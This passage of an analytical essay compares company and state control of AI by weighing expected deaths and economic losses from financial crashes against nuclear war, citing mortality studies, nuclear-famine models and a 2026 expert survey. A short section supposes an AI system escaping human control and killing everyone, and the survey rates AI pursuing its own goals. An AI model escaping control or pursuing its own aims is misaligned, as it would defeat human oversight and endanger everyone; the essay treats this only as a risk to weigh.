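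Public shareholding would do more for fairness than for safety. A fund that collected dividends would share the wealth more widely, but it would not make anyone test a model more carefully. If the fund relied on those dividends, its managers might even prefer faster releases.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both full nationalisation and partial government ownership. He argues that officials would favour well-connected companies, slow innovation, weaken the United States against its rivals and pressure companies over what their AI models may say. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. The US Steel case supports his warning about political interference. He adds that the head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

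Thierer and Khanna both expect state control to slow AI development, but the effect of a slowdown on catastrophic risk is less clear. Khanna accepts that nationalised laboratories might be safer, while Thierer emphasises the danger of falling behind foreign rivals. A slower project could be an advantage if the main danger is an American system that escapes control, but not if China would use the delay to build a more dangerous system first.

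## How a financial crash compares with a war as a harm

A nuclear war could kill thousands of times as many people as a financial crash like that of 2008, so even a small chance of such a war can be worse, measured in deaths, than a much larger chance of a crash. Counting lost output narrows the gap considerably. Whether AI is more dangerous under the control of companies or governments also depends on how much each would change the chances of a crash and of a war.

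### The cost of a crash

Economists estimate the output a crash destroys by comparing what an economy produced with what it would have produced otherwise. The second figure is a guess, and so is how long the gap will last. In a 2010 speech, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated that the financial crisis had lowered world output in 2009 by about 6.5%, or $4 trillion. If the world never made up the lost ground, the loss would recur every year and grow with the economy. Assuming growth of 3% a year and a discount rate of 5%, the total is:

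0.065 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 3.25 years of output

Haldane estimated the lost output at about $200 trillion, or about $60 trillion if only a quarter of the loss was permanent. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas later put the loss for the United States alone at $6–14 trillion. One objection to these figures is that reckless lending had inflated output before 2008, so the economy could not have stayed on its old path. Recovery times varied widely. American output passed its earlier peak by 2011, but Greek output was still below its 2008 level 15 years later.

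Researchers disagree even about whether the crisis raised or lowered deaths. *Economic downturns, universal health coverage, and cancer mortality*, published in the Lancet, linked it to about 260,000 extra cancer deaths between 2008 and 2010 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Unemployment and cuts in public health spending were both associated with higher cancer mortality, and universal health coverage seemed to protect people. One of the researchers, Mahiben Maruthappu, said there could have been "well over 500,000" worldwide, according to Inquirer's *Financial crisis may have caused 500,000 cancer deaths worldwide*. That number is an extrapolation. A separate calculation in the study, which projected earlier trends forward for a few treatable cancers, gave only about 40,000.

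*Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite for the United States. The paper compared areas where unemployment rose a lot between 2007 and 2009 with areas where it rose less. A rise as large as the national one lowered the annual death rate by 2.3% for at least ten years, though the later estimates are less certain. About 2.4 million Americans were dying each year, so that would be roughly 55,000 fewer deaths a year. Cleaner air explains at least a fifth of the fall and possibly all of it, because factories and traffic pollute less in a slump. The paper found no effect on cancer deaths, whereas the Lancet researchers had attributed 18,000 American cancer deaths to the crisis.

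The result surprised specialists. Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed more than 300 experts, of whom half had expected the recession to raise mortality and only 27% had expected it to lower mortality. But a comparison between areas cannot detect harm that reached the whole country at once, such as the effects of the stock market collapse. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite research on almost three dozen countries over 200 years, which associated small recessions with fewer deaths and large ones with more. A crash much worse than the one in 2008 could therefore kill many people, even if the 2008 crash did not.

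Estimates of deaths from the financial crash in Europe depend heavily on the method. In Greece, deaths rose from 9.76 per 1,000 people in 2009 to 11.16 in 2015, but *Trends of Mortality in Greece* (Vardakas, Kyriakidou and colleagues, 2019) found that mortality adjusted for the population's age kept falling until 2014. *Why were there 231 707 more deaths than expected in England* (Darlington-Pollock, Green and Simpson, 2021) compared deaths from 2010 to 2018 with official projections and found more extra deaths where the government had cut local spending. Most of the extra deaths came after 2014, so attributing them to the crash means also attributing to it a policy that the government chose afterwards.

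### The cost of a war

The First World War killed about 20 million people and the Second 70–85 million, or about 3% of the world's population. Both totals are uncertain because hunger and disease killed many civilians whom nobody counted. Output is a poor measure of these losses. American output rose by more than half during the Second World War because bombers count as production. West Germany's cities lay in ruins in 1945, but with American help the country was producing more than before the war by the early 1950s.

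A nuclear war could be far deadlier, mainly through hunger. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could end humanity, cites estimates that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The researchers behind those estimates fed the cooling from a climate model into models of crops and fisheries. Three of their scenarios give these results:

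| War | Weapons used on cities | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller weapons | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger weapons | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Russia against the United States and its allies | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine figures assume that all international food trade stops, that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough to live on and the rest nothing. If the world instead shared its food equally, wasted none and ate the grain it now feeds to animals, there would be enough for everyone even in the second scenario. The same loss of sunlight could therefore starve anywhere from almost nobody to 2.5 billion people, depending on how the survivors behaved, though both perfect sharing and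 a complete end to trade are hard to imagine.

The amount of soot is also in dispute. A rival team led by Jon Reisner, cited in the same review, expects less soot to form and spread. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) says that modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, and that nobody knows how much soot would rise high enough to stay aloft. Its largest suggested scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the table's last row, and it recommends that future studies include targets outside cities. The report concludes that these gaps prevent precise estimates of the consequences of any particular war.

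Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university and civilian government scientists mostly predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while scientists at American nuclear weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories have an interest in making nuclear war look survivable for the attacker. That interest may explain why their scientists look for weaknesses in the famine estimates, but the weaknesses could still be real. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

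Doubt about the famine lowers the expected death toll by less than one might think. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a war between the United States and Russia would starve five billion people, and that otherwise only the explosions would kill. The expected toll is:

0.1 × 5 billion + 0.9 × 360 million = 824 million

### A worked comparison

Suppose that over some period there is a 5% chance of a crash that kills 500,000 people, and a 0.1% chance of a war that kills one billion. Both chances are invented. The expected deaths are:

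- crash: 0.05 × 500,000 = 25,000
- war: 0.001 × 1 billion = 1 million

The war is 40 times worse, although it is 50 times less likely. Changing one input at a time shows what would make the two equal:

| Input | In the example | Needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the crash | 5% | Impossible (200%) |
| Deaths in the crash | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Chance of the war | 0.1% | 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000 |
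| Deaths in the war | 1 billion | 25 million |

A higher probability of a crash cannot reverse the ranking by itself, because even a certain crash would kill only half a million people, fewer than the war's expected toll. But two moderate errors together can reverse it. If the war is ten times less likely than in the example and kills 100 million people instead of a billion, it causes 10,000 expected deaths, and the crash is worse. A 0.1% chance of a war as deadly as the First World War would cause 20,000 expected deaths, also slightly fewer than the crash. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether the war goes nuclear. If Finkelstein and colleagues' result held for the whole world, the crash would save lives, and any chance of war would be worse.

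Deaths alone leave out most of what a crash does to people. To include lost output, one can again value each life at the US figure of $10 million and use Haldane's estimates for the crash. Suppose also that the war permanently halves the world economy of 2009, then worth about $60 trillion a year. The expected losses become:

| What counts | Crash | War |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | $0.25 trillion | $10 trillion |
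| Deaths and output, a quarter of the crash's output loss permanent | $3.25 trillion | $11.5 trillion |
| Deaths and output, all of the crash's output loss permanent | $10.25 trillion | $11.5 trillion |

On the last line, the two harms are almost equal. Anyone who thinks war is obviously the greater danger is therefore assuming either that economies mostly recover from crashes or that money should count for much less than lives. There are good arguments for the second assumption. Under this method, a billion people losing $10,000 each, or $10 trillion in total, is as bad as a million deaths. But governments in poorer countries usually put a lower price on a life, and using their figures would make the crash look worse than the war.

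### Harm that never ends

None of these sums gives extra weight to a disaster from which the world never recovers. *Extinction of the human species* considers a nuclear war unlikely to kill everyone directly. Survivors might still fail to rebuild, whereas a crash comparable to 2008 carries almost no such risk because the factories, records and skilled workers remain.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that civilisation never recovers from the war, and that this prevents 100 billion future lives, about as many as today's birth rate would produce in 750 years. The expected loss is:

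0.001 × 0.01 × 100 billion = 1 million lives

This extra million doubles the harm from the war, and whether to include it is a moral question. Some philosophers think a life that never begins is no loss to anyone, so they would count the extra million as zero. Others count future people as much as people alive today and would use a much larger number than 100 billion. Discounting future lives, as economists do with money, greatly reduces the figure. At 1% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of one today. But it is hard to justify giving people so much less weight because they are born later.

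A permanent dictatorship is even harder to place on a scale of deaths. If it made life a tenth worse for all eight billion people, the loss would equal 800 million years of good life every year. If an early death takes away 40 years of life, that is equivalent to 20 million deaths a year, and the total would pass that of the Second World War in about four years. The figure of a tenth is arbitrary, but even a small permanent harm to everyone would eventually exceed almost any temporary harm.

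### When a crash leads to a war

A financial crash can also damage politics in ways that make war more likely. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers more than 800 elections and 100 financial crises in 20 democracies since 1870. In the five years after a crisis, the far-right vote rose by about a third on average, and the far left gained less. The number of demonstrations, riots and general strikes more than doubled, and government majorities shrank. Other recessions, even very deep ones, did not have the same effect, perhaps because voters blame a financial crisis on bankers and politicians and resent paying for the rescue.

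Most of these effects faded within ten years. Funke and colleagues did not measure war, and almost none of the crises in their data led to a war.

Germany is the main exception. In July 1931, Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank, collapsed and set off a general banking crisis. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2021), in *Financial crises and political radicalization*, used records of 5,610 companies and their banks to identify the towns that depended on it. Incomes fell by about 14% in the average town and by nearly eight percentage points more in the towns that relied on Danatbank. The bank's failure also raised the Nazi vote share in those towns by as much as 2.9 percentage points between 1930 and July 1932, about 15% of the party's average gain. Before the collapse, Nazi support had followed the same trend in those towns as in the others.

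Economic pain only partly explains the surge in Nazi votes after Danatbank failed. The failure of another large bank, Dresdner, did similar economic damage but did not produce the same surge. Nazi propaganda had concentrated on Danatbank, whose head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish. In towns with a long history of anti-Semitism, Danatbank's presence added six points to the Nazi gain. A crash therefore seems most dangerous where a political movement already has someone to blame for it.

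Most of the Nazis' gains had other causes, so the party might have come to power without the banking crisis. However, like Finkelstein and colleagues' comparison between American areas, a comparison between towns misses any effect the crisis had on all of them, so the true contribution could be larger than 15%. The world war also began six years after Hitler's appointment and required many further decisions, some by other governments. The United States suffered a similar depression and remained a democracy.

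In the worked example, suppose a crash raises the chance of the billion-death war by 1 in 10,000. This adds:

0.05 × 0.0001 × 1 billion = 5,000 expected deaths

The crash's total rises from 25,000 to 30,000. If the crash raised the chance of war by 1 in 2,000, it would cause as many expected deaths through war as it does directly, and at about 2% it would match the whole danger from war in the example. To avoid counting these deaths twice, the original 0.1% must cover only wars that start in other ways. The historical studies cannot establish which of these increases is right, because one world war that followed a banking crisis is not enough to measure a rate. But even a link too weak for historians to detect could account for a large part of the harm from a crash.

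### The difference a controller makes

It would be easy to take the worked example as a verdict on the two kinds of controller, with 25,000 expected deaths for companies and a million for states. That would be a mistake, because armies would exist even if companies built all the AI, and banks would exist even if governments did. Most of the risk of nuclear war has nothing to do with who controls AI, so it appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. What remains is the change that each controller makes:

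extra deaths under state control = (change in chance of crash × 500,000) + (change in chance of war × 1 billion)

Suppose a move from company to state control would cut the chance of the crash from 5% to 3% and raise the chance of the war from 0.1% to 0.11%. The first change would prevent 10,000 expected deaths and the second would add 100,000, so the move would do more harm than good. If the chance of war instead fell to 0.09%, the move would prevent 110,000 expected deaths. An increase of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of war, which is too small for anyone to measure, would cancel the benefit of a two-point cut in the chance of a crash.

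The evidence on these changes is mixed. A state AI project could provoke an attack, and the pursuit of profit could inflate the price of AI shares. But armies also rent companies' models, and depositors using a government's model could start a bank run.

The usual pairing of companies with crashes and states with wars therefore describes where harms appear better than it describes who causes them. Giving officers more time to check targets might prevent more expected deaths than changing who owns the AI, even if it did nothing for the financial system.

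### If people lose control of AI

An AI system that escaped human control and killed everyone would cause eight billion deaths, not counting future generations. Lowering the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points would prevent eight million expected deaths, eight times the total for war in the example. For anyone who considers this a serious possibility, small differences in how careful each controller is could outweigh everything else.

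The controller's motive matters before an AI system could start pursuing its own aims, because it affects how long the controller tests the system, whether the controller stops after a warning sign and whether outsiders can inspect the system. If the system does pursue its own aims, its developer's wish to make money or defend a country does not make it less harmful.

This argument has two limits. Motive can also affect how much damage an escaped system could do, since an army has reason to connect its AI to weapons and a company has reason to connect it to millions of customers. And if people keep control, the controller's aims matter a great deal, because the AI will carry them out. With a chance p of losing control, the expected harm is:

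p × (harm from the escaped system) + (1 − p) × (harm from what the controller does with an obedient one)

Many disagreements about company and state control are partly disagreements about p. Someone who thinks p is high should prefer whichever controller takes more care, while someone who thinks it is close to zero should worry mainly about what each controller wants and who could stop it.

### What 272 experts thought

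Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to judge 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to 2030. They did this once assuming current practices continue and once assuming companies and governments take cost-effective precautions.

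For five of the risks most relevant to the choice of controller, the average chance of a catastrophe was:

| Risk | Current practices (95% confidence interval) | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
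| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

These numbers do not show whether a crash or a war is worse. An event reaches the top level of harm if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which implies a value of only $100,000 per life. On this scale, the 2008 crisis and a nuclear war that killed five billion people would both count as catastrophic. A financial crash was not one of the 24 risks, although the experts placed finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, alongside information and national security. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between companies and between states, so its rating does not show which of the two is the more dangerous controller.

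The panel may also be too pessimistic. Its members are AI risk specialists, many of them volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew well. Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher chances than forecasters with good track records do. The researchers describe the percentages as a summary of what the experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The confidence intervals show how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether the experts all share an error. Because the intervals overlap, even the order of the five risks is uncertain.

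The effect of precautions may be more useful for comparing controllers. The experts expected precautions to lower the risk from racing by about ten points and the risk from power centralisation by about seven. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk that starts higher has more room to fall, but racing started slightly lower and was still expected to fall further. The experts who rated racing apparently thought ordinary policy could do a lot to reduce its risk, and racing is one of the main problems that a merger under government control is meant to solve. Those who rated power centralisation, which such a merger could make worse, were less hopeful.
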